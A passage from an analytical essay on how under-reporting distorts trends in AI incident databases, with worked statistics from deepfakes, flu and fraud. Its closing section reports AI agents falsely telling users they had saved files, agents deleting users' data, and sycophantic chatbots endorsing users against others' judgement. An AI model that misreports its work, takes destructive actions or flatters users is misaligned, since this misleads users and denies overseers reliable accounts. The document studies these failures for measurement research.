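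Two things besides the danger of each deepfake could have driven that surge. People had more tools for making deepfakes, and the public was paying more attention to them. To account for the tools, Abraham and colleagues used eight popular deepfake programs on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users can give a program a star, much like a bookmark. The researchers added up the stars but halved the weight of each one every 24 months, because old software falls out of use. For public attention, they used Google's index of worldwide searches for "deepfake". In simplified form, their model is:

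log(expected incidents) = log(weighted stars) + *a* + *b* × (Google searches)

The constant *a* sets the overall level, and *b* is the estimated effect of public attention. Abraham and colleagues call the gap between the actual and expected numbers of incidents "excess risk". They then used software to look for lasting changes in its average. Excess risk rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for all 43 remaining months, about 0.43 standard deviations above the baseline.

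The researchers link this change to the release of two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion. But both programs first appeared in 2023, so they cannot explain a change that began in March 2022. The researchers' estimate that a policy TikTok adopted in August 2020 significantly reduced deepfake risk also looks doubtful, because the AIID was recording almost no deepfake incidents at the time.

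### Why Google searches cannot reveal falling coverage

The adjustment assumes that a deepfake's chance of news coverage depends only on the level of public interest in deepfakes. That may be wrong, because people can stay interested in the subject after editors have tired of individual cases.

Abraham and colleagues give an example of the difference. In early 2026, the AIID said in a blog post that deepfake-enabled fraud had become "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. Such an article may lead many people to search for "deepfake", even if it describes no new victim in enough detail to create an entry.

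Suppose deepfake scams rise from 100 to 1,000 a month because ten times as many people use the tools, while the share that makes the news falls from 10 to 1 per cent. The AIID gets ten entries a month both before and after. If the weighted stars also rise tenfold and searches do not change, the model will predict ten times as many entries. It will treat the missing 90 per cent of entries as a fall in risk, even though each use of the tools is as dangerous as before.

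The step in 2022 is still informative, because falling coverage would tend to hide an increase. The slight downward drift in excess risk over the 43 months afterwards is harder to interpret. Under the researchers' full set of rules, that drift puts deepfakes in the phase "endemic and mitigated", meaning that safeguards are containing the harm. Abraham and colleagues chose "endemic and unmitigated" instead, because nobody had shown that any outside measure had broadly reduced the risk. Their caution seems sensible, since a slow loss of interest among journalists would produce the same drift.

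Abraham and colleagues found that the step remained when they changed the half-life of the stars and several statistical settings. None of these tests varied the chance that a deepfake would make the news. They acknowledge that their results describe patterns of reporting, not the true rate of incidents.

### What fraud figures add

Reports from victims could provide the missing comparison. British fraud reports in which victims identified AI as a factor rose almost fivefold, to 956 in 2025–26, while AIID entries of all kinds grew by 55 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The comparison is loose because the British figures cover all uses of AI in fraud and may partly reflect greater awareness.

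Those 956 reports from one country in one year are more than three times the number of deepfake incidents the AIID had collected worldwide in eight and a half years. If victims report AI fraud about as often as other fraud, in roughly one case in 13, the reports would represent more than 12,000 frauds. The true number would be higher if many victims never realised that a voice or video was fake.

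A regular victim survey would get around the reluctance to report, but it would still miss fakes that nobody noticed. It might help to ask first about losses to impersonators and only then about signs of AI, so that respondents could describe a scam without knowing how the scammer made it.

Deepfakes do not seem to have lost their news value as much as invented citations have. Atherton placed 38 of the 101 entries for August to October 2025 under deepfakes and the monetisation of attention, while remarking how ordinary such fraud had become. One likely reason is that scammers keep impersonating new celebrities, which gives journalists new stories. Entries from early 2025 include fake endorsements by Whoopi Goldberg and an impersonation of Pierce Brosnan. Atherton noted that news stories tend to centre on well-known people, although fraudsters also target small local businesses, such as a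 game and coffee shop in Montana that lost money to a cloned voice. A harm can therefore stay in the news while coverage of its ordinary victims disappears.

### One scam, one entry or forty

Even when journalists report every case, the count depends on how editors group them. Paeth and colleagues call this the problem of multiplicity. The AIID proposes recording an incident as a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as one already on file. This saves editors' time and keeps the list readable, but the count of main entries doesn't grow when the harm repeats.

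Deepfake scams are hard to fit into this scheme because different criminals may use different tools to run nearly identical adverts. Booth (2026) reports in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, an article for TIME, that more than a third of AIID incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Editors often cannot tell whether two scams used the same system. Atherton describes the choice as one between logging another deepfake advert and waiting until the pattern has repeated often enough to call it a cluster.

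The AIID has both grouped and separated reports of Quantum AI, a fraud that uses fake celebrity endorsements to sell investments. Atherton made Incident 1236 the central entry for the whole operation, which has been active in many countries. A fake video of the Irish presidential candidate Heather Humphreys, part of the same group of scams, has its own entry as Incident 1207. If editors gave 40 such adverts an entry each in one year and put the next year's 80 under a single entry, the count would fall from 40 to one while the number of adverts doubled.

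Grouping also affects when a harm appears to have happened. Incident 1236 is dated 1 January 2020 because the scam apparently began around then. When the database is sorted by incident date, more than five years of fraud appears as one event in January 2020.

Some entries are even broader. One covers a call centre in Tbilisi that allegedly defrauded over 6,000 people, and another covers chatbots allegedly used in romance scams aimed at nearly a third of New Zealand's dating-app users. Each counts as one incident, the same as the shop in Montana. Atherton acknowledges that entries like these can represent thousands of separate harms. Paeth and colleagues note that news stories often merge cases into a larger narrative and omit the details editors would need to separate them.

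### When another article adds nothing

Contributors also decide what is worth adding. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 AIID incidents and their 4,743 reports. Most submitters had sent only one report, but a handful had sent hundreds, and the most active were current or former editors. The database's coverage therefore depends heavily on what a few people still find interesting.

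One submitter in the study described stopping once further articles about an incident already in the database offered nothing new. This is reasonable and does not change the number of incidents, nor is it evidence that anyone ignored new ones. However, the database would miss incidents if contributors also skipped a new deepfake scam because only the victim was different.

The number of articles per incident seems to have fallen. Richards and colleagues' data, from March 2025, average 4.9 reports per incident. By 13 October, according to Abraham and colleagues, the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports. It had gained 238 incidents but only about 557 reports, or 2.3 per new incident. The October totals look rounded, and newer incidents had less time to gather articles, so this is only a hint that interest in each incident is declining. The average would be worth tracking because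 coverage of a harm might shrink to one article per incident before it stops entirely.

### Two readings of a fall in 2025

Booth reports that the number of incidents recorded in the AIID grew by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, and that more were recorded in the first ten months of 2025 than in all of 2024. But recorded incidents involving AI-generated misinformation or discrimination fell in 2025, while those arising from people's interactions with chatbots increased.

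An encouraging explanation for fewer reports is that developers made models more accurate and less biased, or that companies became more careful about where they used them. Another is that a chatbot stating a falsehood, or an algorithm treating a group unfairly, was no longer very newsworthy. Atherton told Booth that present harms must not become "part of the background noise". Simon Mylius, a researcher who helped build the tool that sorts the incidents, agreed, and named misinformation among the harms that are less obvious in any single incident but significant when added together.

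The second reading has some support, at least for invented court citations. Charlotin's database contained about 70 decisions from before 2025 and about 640 from 2025, so such cases rose sharply in the year when recorded misinformation fell. Vaquill's count of American cases involving lawyers, which also includes decisions found later, rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025. However, invented citations are only a small part of AI misinformation, and other kinds may have declined.

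The fall could also come from how the data were sorted. Booth's malicious-use category includes deliberate disinformation, so a fake political video may count as malicious use rather than misinformation. A language model assigned the categories, and the researchers had not fully validated its classifications. If the 2025 figures covered only the ten months to October, a category with a steady monthly count would also appear to have fallen by 17 per cent.

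Discrimination is harder to check, because no similar court database exists for it and the people affected may not know it happened. When an algorithm unfairly rejects a job applicant, the applicant usually sees only the rejection. Outside auditors could send the same system matched applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent sex or ethnicity, then repeat the test each year. The results would show whether the system had become fairer, even without complaints from applicants or newspaper coverage.

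## Correcting a trend when reporting has changed

A common harm that is rarely reported can produce the same count as a rare harm that is usually reported, as Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) note in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data*. Statisticians call this a lack of identifiability, and collecting more counts of the same kind does not solve it.

Every correction needs information from outside the count of reports, such as a survey, an audit or a second record. Without that information, an analyst can only make an assumption about reporting and check how much the result depends on it.

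### Safer AI or fewer reports?

In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether AI now causes fewer incidents per use. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, carried out the analysis. AIUC underwrites AI insurance, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI is insurable.

The researchers built two indices, each starting at 1 in 2023. The incident index averages AIID entries about generative AI, lawsuits, and figures from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as how much content they removed and how many accounts they banned. The usage index averages ChatGPT and Gemini user numbers, ChatGPT messages, the volume of text models process, and business spending on AI models, which counts double. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents per use had fallen to 19.6 per cent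 of their 2023 level.

Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that AI has become more reliable and that people have learned where it works. But the ratio combines two changes:

change in incidents per use = change in harm per use × change in reporting probability

Every row of this table fits their data equally well.

| Reporting probability in 2025 (2023 = 1) | True number of harms (2023 = 1) | Harm per use |
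|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 | down 80% |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | down 61% |
| 0.2 | 19 | down 2% |
| 0.1 | 38 | up 96% |

If the reporting probability fell to a fifth, there was no improvement. That drop would require a reporting elasticity of about 0.55, between the rough estimates for self-driving crashes (0.4) and invented court citations (0.6 to 0.8).

Trout and colleagues acknowledge the problem in an appendix. They expect individual incidents to attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, and more when AI is getting a lot of attention. Of the two effects, they "suspect underreporting heavily dominates". In the main text, they instead say that the result holds up under sensitivity tests, which removed one or two data series at a time. With any one series removed, the ratio was still between 11.2 and 30.9 per cent, but varying the mix of sources does not show whether reporting changed.

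The individual series give weak evidence that news coverage has shrunk. From 2024 to 2025, ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold. OpenAI's moderation figures grew almost as fast, so their ratio to messages fell only to 87.5 per cent of its 2024 level. AIID entries of all kinds grew by 55 per cent, so entries per message fell to about 27 per cent of the 2024 level. Shrinking news coverage would produce a gap like this, because OpenAI's figures don't depend on journalists. The evidence is weak because OpenAI may have become better at catching violations, and its figures largely cover misuse by customers rather than mistakes by the model.

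### Multipliers: undoing each filter

One way to correct a count is to estimate how many cases each filter removes and then put them back. Reed, Angulo and colleagues (2009), in *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*, did this for swine flu. Laboratories had confirmed 43,677 American cases by 23 July, and the researchers used surveys and outbreak investigations to estimate how many patients had dropped out at each step. These are their ranges for people who did not go into hospital:

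| Step | Share who passed |
|---|---|
| Patient sought medical care | 42–58% |
| Doctor took a sample | 19–34% |
| Doctor sent the sample for a confirmatory test | 20–30% until 12 May, 5–15% afterwards |
| Test detected the virus | 90–100% |
| Result reached the CDC | 95–100% |

Multiplying the midpoints for the early period gives 3.1 per cent, or about one reported case for every 33 real ones. Nobody knew the exact shares, so Reed and colleagues drew random values from the ranges 10,000 times. They estimated 3.0 million cases in total, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 5.7 million.

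The third step changed because the number of cases put laboratories under pressure. On 12 May, doctors received new guidance to concentrate testing on hospital patients. The multiplier for everyone else rose from 33 to 84. Someone who kept using the early multiplier, however carefully calculated, would have estimated 1.3 million cases outside hospital instead of 3.0 million.

Multipliers go out of date like this whenever reporting changes. *A Perspective on Multiple Waves of Influenza Pandemics* used a multiplier of 700 for the whole pandemic because many doctors and hospitals soon stopped testing. This figure may differ from Reed and colleagues' partly because they counted people with symptoms rather than everyone infected. But applying the same multiplier throughout does not correct the trend either. If reporting got worse during the pandemic, 700 is too high for the early weeks and too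 low for the later ones.

The same thing can happen between groups. Reed and colleagues estimated a multiplier of 2.7 to correct for under-detection of flu in hospital patients. *Influenza Illness and Hospitalizations Averted by Influenza Vaccination in the United States* applied it to all ages and to every season from 2005 to 2011. *Estimating Influenza Disease Burden from Population-Based Surveillance Data in the United States* reported new measurements of under-detection, which gave multipliers from 2.1 to 5.2, depending on age. The CDC now adjusts for how often people seek care and get tested, and it has produced weekly estimates during each flu season since 2018, according to *Responding to the Return of Influenza in the United States*.

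For AI harms, analysts still borrow old multipliers. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 about a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that it associates with AI-generated media, and about 62,000 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues scale these up using Anderson's estimate that 4.8 per cent of fraud victims complain officially, which gives about 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. These totals are a better guide to the size of the problem, but they show the same growth as the complaints, about a half, because both years are multiplied by the same number. Correcting the trend requires a separate multiplier for each year, which Anderson's surveys can't supply because the latest was in 2017.

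### Severe cases as an anchor

Some harms are so serious that somebody records nearly all of them. If an analyst also knows how many minor cases occur for each severe one, the severe cases can stand in for the rest:

estimated harms = severe cases × harms per severe case

*Annual estimates of the burden of seasonal influenza in the United States* describes how influenza researchers began in 2009 to estimate milder illness from hospital admissions. This helps because severe cases are less likely than mild ones to go unrecorded as a disease spreads. Similarly, newspapers kept covering large protests at a steady rate while their coverage of small ones varied.

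Even severe cases are seldom all recorded. A multiplier of 2.7 means that the CDC heard about only 37 per cent of hospital patients with swine flu. The ratio of minor to severe cases is even harder to estimate. Reed and colleagues estimated that 0.45 per cent of people with symptoms went into hospital, with a range of 0.16 to 1.2 per cent. One hospital patient could therefore represent between about 80 and 600 people with symptoms.

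The ratio also depends on who falls ill. *The Ratio of Emergency Department Visits for ILI to Seroprevalence* (Hopkins, Kite-Powell and colleagues, 2014) compared emergency visits in four Florida counties with a survey of blood samples that showed how many people had caught the virus. There were 44 infections for every visit overall, but about 20 among children under five and 144 among people over 64. If infections shifted from young children to older people, visits might fall even as total infections rose.

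Fatal crashes could serve as an anchor for self-driving cars, because the police investigate them whether or not a person was driving. But there are so few that a rise from two to four in a year might be chance. For chatbots, the difficulty is attribution, because officials record a suicide but may never learn that the person had been confiding in a chatbot.

The ratio could also change as people use AI for more serious things. Trout and colleagues think that the worst incidents are becoming more severe. They contrast an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 with the recent lawsuits over deaths. If deaths are growing faster than minor failures, an estimate that scales up from deaths will overstate the growth in minor failures.

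### Surveys and random samples

A repeated survey takes a new measurement of the harm each time, so it still works if people stop reporting. In *Estimating the Disease Burden of 2009 Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1)*, Sypsa, Bonovas and colleagues (2011) used telephone surveys of 1,000 Greek households, repeated for 25 consecutive weeks. They asked about flu-like illness, which has many causes, so they combined the answers with laboratory monitoring of the virus. They also made separate estimates for high and mild fever, since the total depends on what counts as flu-like.

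A victim survey for AI harms could ask a random sample of people each month whether a chatbot had given them advice that cost them money or made them ill. It would have the same gaps as other victim surveys, and it would need large samples to measure rare harms. If the share of people affected doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, two surveys of 1,000 people each would probably not be enough to rule out chance, but pooling several months of surveys would be.

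A company with complete logs could review a fixed share of conversations at random, as New York did with Lyme disease reports, instead of relying on people to notice failures. Suppose it reviews one conversation in 1,000. In the first year, it checks 10,000 of 10 million conversations and finds 20 failures, so it estimates 20,000 in total. In the second year, it checks 30,000 of 30 million and finds 45, so it estimates 45,000. The estimate has grown 2.25-fold, but the 95 per cent range from chance alone is 1.3 to 3.8. The company can narrow that range by reviewing more conversations.

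Reviewers' standards can change too. After reading hundreds of flattering answers, they may stop seeing mild flattery as a failure, much as students stopped calling in-between dots blue when blue dots became common. To check for this, the company could mix some of last year's conversations in with this year's, without telling the reviewers, and see whether the old conversations get the same verdicts as before.

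The main obstacle is that companies have reasons not to do this, or at least not to publish the results. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), McGregor, who founded the AIID, notes that a written record of harms can become evidence against the company in court. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports, which McGregor calls "incident analogues", but don't label any of them as harm. McGregor suggests that company lawyers help turn these records into engineering requirements, and that governments start with AI security incidents, where reporting is less contentious. Neither step would necessarily give outsiders a usable count.

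### What two databases can tell us about cases both missed

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching another batch. If a third of the second batch are marked, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. This method, called capture–recapture, also works on lists of incidents.

Suppose one database has 120 incidents of some kind, another has 90, and 30 appear in both. A third of the second database's incidents are also in the first, so the first has probably captured about a third of the total, or 120 out of 360. A standard formula, which corrects a bias in small samples, gives a slightly lower figure:

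estimated total = (120 + 1) × (90 + 1) ÷ (30 + 1) − 1 ≈ 354

The two databases hold 180 different incidents between them, so they have apparently missed about 174.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026), a study of deaths in Gaza, gives the conditions for the simplest version of capture-recapture to work. The population must not change between the two captures. Every case must have the same chance of getting onto a given list, and that chance must be well above zero. Getting onto one list must not affect the chance of getting onto the other. The analyst must also match cases correctly between the lists.

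AI incident databases break most of these rules. Duplicate and fragmented entries make incidents hard to match, and missed matches make the estimate too high. If an analyst recognised only 20 of the 30 shared incidents, the formula would give an estimate of 523.

Shared news sources push the estimate the other way. Both the AIID and the AIM are more likely to include a big story than a small one. Imagine that the news covers 400 incidents, of which 100 are big stories and 300 are small:

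| | Big stories (100) | Small stories (300) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first database | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| In the second database | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| In both | 36 | 6 | 42 |

The databases are the same size as before, and neither copies from the other. But they overlap more because both are more likely to include big stories, so the formula now gives 255 incidents when the actual number is 400.

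*On the estimation of population size* (2017) describes this kind of overlap as a frequent cause of underestimates in public health. Passing cases directly from one list to another is also a problem. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) call such cases "precaptured" because they were not found independently for the second list. An AIID contributor who found incidents by browsing the AIM would create the same problem.

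More lists help to some extent. A review of French health databases, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, recommends at least three, because checking whether two sources depend on each other requires a third. Analysts with only two lists can assume different amounts of dependence and see how the estimate changes. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) does this with two lists of casualties. Assuming a little dependence barely changed the estimate, while assuming strong dependence raised it considerably, though by less than a factor of ten.

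Capture–recapture can correct for news-covered incidents that the databases miss, but not for harms that the news never covers, however many news-based lists are used. Suppose that in the first example 1,000 harms occurred and journalists covered 360 of them. If one database found a third of the covered cases and the other found a quarter, they would have 120 and 90 incidents, with 30 in common. The estimate of 354 would then be close to the number of covered incidents but far below the number of harms. If harms tripled the next year while journalists still covered 360, the estimate would stay at 354.

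The method is more useful when the lists come from different kinds of source. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) applies a more flexible version to the International Organization for Migration's database of deaths at sea, which held 1,562 deadly incidents from 2014 to 2025. The paper sorts the sources for each incident into international organisations, governments, charities and the media. Its model allows reporting by one group to depend on reporting by the others, and to vary with the year and the number of deaths.

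Zens and Sigman estimate that there were between 2,200 and 2,591 incidents, so the database had 60 to 71 per cent of them. It had a larger share of the deaths, probably 66 to 85 per cent, because the incidents it missed tended to be small. The overall reporting probability looked fairly steady. But they warn that this may conceal two opposite changes, as monitoring of large disasters improved while the average incident became smaller and so harder to detect.

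Someone could try this with the AIID by sorting the sources listed in each entry. The migrant study also shows a risk in this method. A source may have reported an incident but be missing from the entry because nobody added it. If contributors stop adding articles once an incident is on file, the sources will seem to overlap less than they do, and the estimate of missing incidents will be too high.

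### Models that start from an outside estimate

Stoner and colleagues corrected Brazil's tuberculosis counts for 2012 to 2014 with a two-part model. One part predicts the true number of cases in each of 557 areas from conditions such as unemployment and crowded housing. The other predicts the share of cases each area reports from how quickly patients there start treatment, a sign of how well the local health programme works.

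The researchers could not determine from the model alone whether the national reporting rate was 50 or 90 per cent, so they used estimates from the World Health Organization, which had put Brazil's detection rate at 91, 84 and 87 per cent in the three years. They treated these figures as uncertain and built in the assumption that the average rate was probably between about 70 and 96 per cent. The results suggest that tens of thousands of cases may have gone unreported each year. The share of cases reported in areas where very few patients started treatment promptly was about two-thirds of the share in areas where nearly all did.

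Stoner and colleagues also tested the approach on simulated data, where they knew the true numbers. It worked well if the starting estimate was roughly right or suitably vague. When they gave the model a confident estimate that was far from the truth, its ranges often missed the true numbers. Complete counts from a few areas reduced the uncertainty more than a more confident starting estimate did. For AI, this suggests auditing a few places thoroughly, for example by checking every citation filed in a few courts for a month.

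The model can also produce wrong estimates if the analyst puts a factor in the wrong part of it. If unemployment makes people less likely to see a doctor as well as more likely to catch tuberculosis, the model will attribute some missing reports to a lower rate of disease. Google searches for "deepfake" have the same problem, since people may search because journalists are covering the topic or because they themselves have been scammed.

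Brazil's tuberculosis reporting rate was high and had been measured, but there is no comparable figure for AI incidents. The tuberculosis model also used one average rate for all three years. To correct a trend, an analyst would need outside evidence of how the reporting rate had changed, and that change is uncertain.

### Comparing two years of chatbot failures

Mengesha and colleagues designed their method for cases in which nobody has good data. The analyst first asks a precise question, specifying who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, preferring direct measurement, then a combination of partial sources, then expert judgement. If experts can't narrow a figure to within a factor of 100, the analyst gives no answer.

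The two trends lead to one of four labels:

| | Harm per exposure rising | Harm per exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Escalating | Mitigating |
| **Exposure falling** | Concentrating | Receding |

Their main example is conversations in which Americans tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. No public source counts these, so the researchers built an estimate:

1. They estimated the number of Americans using chatbots each week from ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users who live in the United States. The total rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025.
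2. They multiplied by 0.15 per cent, which is OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
3. They estimated how often chatbots responded badly, based on OpenAI's tests of its models. The failure rate was about 60 per cent until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October.

Exposure tripled from about 4 million conversations in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while failures rose by a factor of 1.7, from about 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm per exposure fell by almost half, so the trend is labelled "mitigating" even though total harm grew.

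To allow for error, the researchers then assumed that each harm figure could be off by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure figure by a factor of 1.5, and had a computer draw random values within those limits. "Mitigating" received a weight of 59 per cent, "escalating" 10 per cent and "unclassifiable" 32 per cent. Under the same assumptions, failures could have changed by a factor of anywhere from 0.6 to 4.4, so the total may have fallen.

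Mengesha and colleagues treat all these errors as independent, which probably makes the improvement look less certain than their own figures imply. They calculated failures by multiplying the number of conversations by the failure rate, so a mistake in the number of conversations affects both sides of the comparison and cancels out. That leaves the failure rate, which fell from 60 per cent to an average of about 33 per cent. The label therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's tests of its own models and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace.

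### Do stable biases cancel out?

Mengesha and colleagues' comparison of two periods is reliable only if the last term of this equation is close to one:

measured growth = true growth × (share captured in the second period ÷ share captured in the first)

Their own example shows that the share of failures captured by a news-based count can change a lot. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase, while estimated failures grew 1.7-fold. The count overstated the growth because the share captured apparently rose by a factor of 3.6. If someone had used the AIID entries to measure harm, they would have found six times the harm with three times the exposure. Harm per exposure would have appeared to double, and the label would have been "escalating" instead of "mitigating".

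Mengesha and colleagues avoided that mistake by using the AIID only to set a minimum. Their software also doesn't report a trend if either period has fewer than three matches. Because the first year had only two entries, chance could also explain much of the sixfold rise. Of the 12 entries for 2025, six described individual people, three described safety tests and three were general accounts of the problem. When the software estimated the number of harms described instead of counting entries, the total went from two to between 10,000 and 110,000, almost entirely because of two of the general accounts.

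The estimate built from OpenAI's figures also has biases that may change over time. OpenAI published the 0.15 per cent figure in October 2025, and the researchers applied it to both years. If the true share was 0.10 per cent in 2024, because fewer people then turned to chatbots for emotional support, failures grew 2.5-fold rather than 1.7-fold. ChatGPT's share of users also fell from around 80 to 60 per cent. If other chatbots failed twice as often as ChatGPT, their growing share would raise the growth factor by about another 17 per cent.

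A change in reporting bias matters less when the trend is strong and the record is good. Mengesha and colleagues also examined self-driving cars. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. But American regulators narrowed the reporting rules in June 2025, so the bias differed between the two years. If the crash rate had not really fallen, the old rules would have recorded about 1,760 crashes in 2025. The new rules would then have excluded over 40 per cent of the year's crashes, even though they applied for just over half of it. That seems unlikely, so the cars probably became safer per mile, if the mileage estimates are roughly right.

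News-based databases are less reassuring. Journalists may change what they cover, and the AIID "still constantly refines" its criteria for adding incidents, according to McGregor.

### Working out a range

A single corrected number would suggest more knowledge than anyone has about most AI harms. An analyst can still narrow down the possibilities:

1. **Choose one harm.** Specify the people at risk, the event to count and the two periods. A mixture of lawsuits, banned accounts and deepfakes has no single reporting probability to correct.
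2. **Make the two counts comparable.** Remove duplicates, apply the same definition to both periods, allow for late reports, and keep general accounts separate from individual cases.
3. **Set limits on the change in reporting.** Use a survey, audit or independent record from both periods if there is one. Otherwise, borrow a low and a high value from the most similar harm that somebody has measured, and say where they came from. Allow for publicity as well as fatigue.
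4. **Divide the growth in the count by each limit.** This gives a range for the growth in true harm.
5. **Divide by the growth in exposure, if anyone can estimate it.** If they can't, stop at the previous step.
6. **Find the break-even point.** Work out how much reporting would have to change to reverse the conclusion, and ask whether that is plausible.

Investment fraud in the United States makes a reasonable trial. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025, an increase of 52 per cent. Nobody surveyed American victims in both years, so the limits have to come from somewhere else. In England and Wales, the number of reports per surveyed fraud fell by 27 per cent in one recent year and rose by 4 per cent in another. Using those as the limits:

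lowest growth = 1.52 ÷ 1.04 ≈ 1.5

highest growth = 1.52 ÷ 0.73 ≈ 2.1

So investment fraud probably grew by a factor of between 1.5 and 2.1. It could have stayed flat only if victims had become about 50 per cent more likely to complain within a year, which is far outside the British range. We can therefore be much more confident that fraud increased than in any particular estimate of how much.

The role of AI is less clear. The FBI first published a section on AI in its report for 2025. About 4,400 of that year's investment fraud complaints mentioned AI, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with. No one knows how many people scammers tried to deceive with deepfakes, either. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that attempts grew faster than losses, which would mean that people are getting better at spotting these scams, but they leave the question unclassified. A survey that asked the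 same people about both attempts and losses, and repeated the questions a year later, could settle much of this question.

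## Flattery, deception and cheating: would mundane alignment failures leave a record?

An AI coding agent told its user that it had saved some files to disk. The user asked it twice to check, and it confirmed that the files were there. It hadn't saved them, and the user lost the data. This is one of 698 cases in *Scheming in the wild*, which collects misbehaviour by AI systems from users' posts on X.

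A false claim like this is an alignment failure, because neither the developer nor the user wants it. It is also mundane, since most people who ran into it once would just save the file again. Flattery by chatbots and cheating by agents are often just as forgettable. Corrections for under-reporting usually start from a count of reports, but these failures might never be reported at all.

The argument that they would go unrecorded has four premises:

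1. A single occurrence usually does little damage.
2. Users often don't notice it, or don't mind.
3. News organisations want something new.
4. The law requires companies to report only serious events.

Incident databases get nearly all their information from users, journalists and companies. A failure that none of them has a reason to report could become very common and still be almost absent from the databases. But both premises have exceptions, and some records don't depend on anyone making a report.

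### Most single failures do little damage

*Scheming in the wild* used a language model to score each post from 0 to 9, with higher scores for more serious behaviour and stronger evidence that an AI system had acted against its user's wishes or concealed something. Of the 698 cases, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that counted. One scored 8, and none scored 9. Most of the harm was limited or easy to undo, partly because the agents worked mainly with code, which programmers tend to back up.

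There were exceptions. One agent destroyed a system that held two and a half years of students' work. Another misread an instruction to clear a cache and deleted everything on a user's D: drive, including years of photographs, though the same mistake would have been harmless in an empty folder.

A mundane failure can leave a record through the rare cases that cause serious harm. If one unauthorised deletion in 10,000 destroys something irreplaceable, an increase in deletions should eventually show up in a database of disasters. But better backups would reduce the number of disasters even if agents deleted files as often as before.

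Flattery rarely causes a sudden disaster. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, point out that harms that build up over months or years, such as a loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear in databases of single events.

Li and colleagues also found that most of the 499 incidents they reviewed harmed someone other than the system's user. A person who appears in a fake video has good reason to complain, but when a chatbot misleads only its user, and the user is happy with the answer, there may be nobody to complain.

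### Users often like the answers that mislead them

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, on average. One set of 2,000 questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where other members had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

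They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Some got a chatbot that endorsed what they had done, and others got one that didn't. The first group rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends.

People nevertheless preferred the flattering chatbots. Across the experiments, they rated flattering answers 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. They also trusted these chatbots more and, in the experiments that reported a percentage, said they were 13 per cent more likely to return. Many described the chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

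The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral answers, so some of the gap may be due to criticism rather than flattery. Nobody checked who was at fault in the real quarrels, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been right. The researchers also measured only what people intended to do just after a single conversation. But if flattery does make people less likely to apologise, it also harms the other person in the quarrel, who has no way of knowing that a chatbot was involved.

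Evidence from ordinary use points the same way. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, might distort a user's beliefs, make moral judgements for them or take over their personal decisions. Two of the lead researchers worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders rarely get. The team used language models to rate each conversation so that nobody had to read users' private messages.

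Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems were more likely than average to be rated thumbs up, even when there were signs that the user had come to believe something false.

Ratings were well below average in another group of conversations, where users had acted on the chatbot's advice and often regretted it. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote for them, then come back to say things like "it wasn't me". So people do object to a harm once they recognise it. The ratings cover whole conversations and come only from users who chose to give them. Even so, a company that relied on them to find failures would count many of the worst conversations as successes.

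The second premise therefore holds well for flattery. It is weaker for false claims about work, because users who discover one are usually angry. But someone who trusts an agent's claim that it has tested a program may never run the tests, and so may never discover that the claim was false.

### A steady failure is not news

In 2025, the BBC reported that OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT "dangerously" sycophantic. This was news because the chatbot's behavior had changed and the company had reversed the change. A chatbot that is as flattering this month as it was last month gives a reporter much less to write about, even if it has twice as many users.

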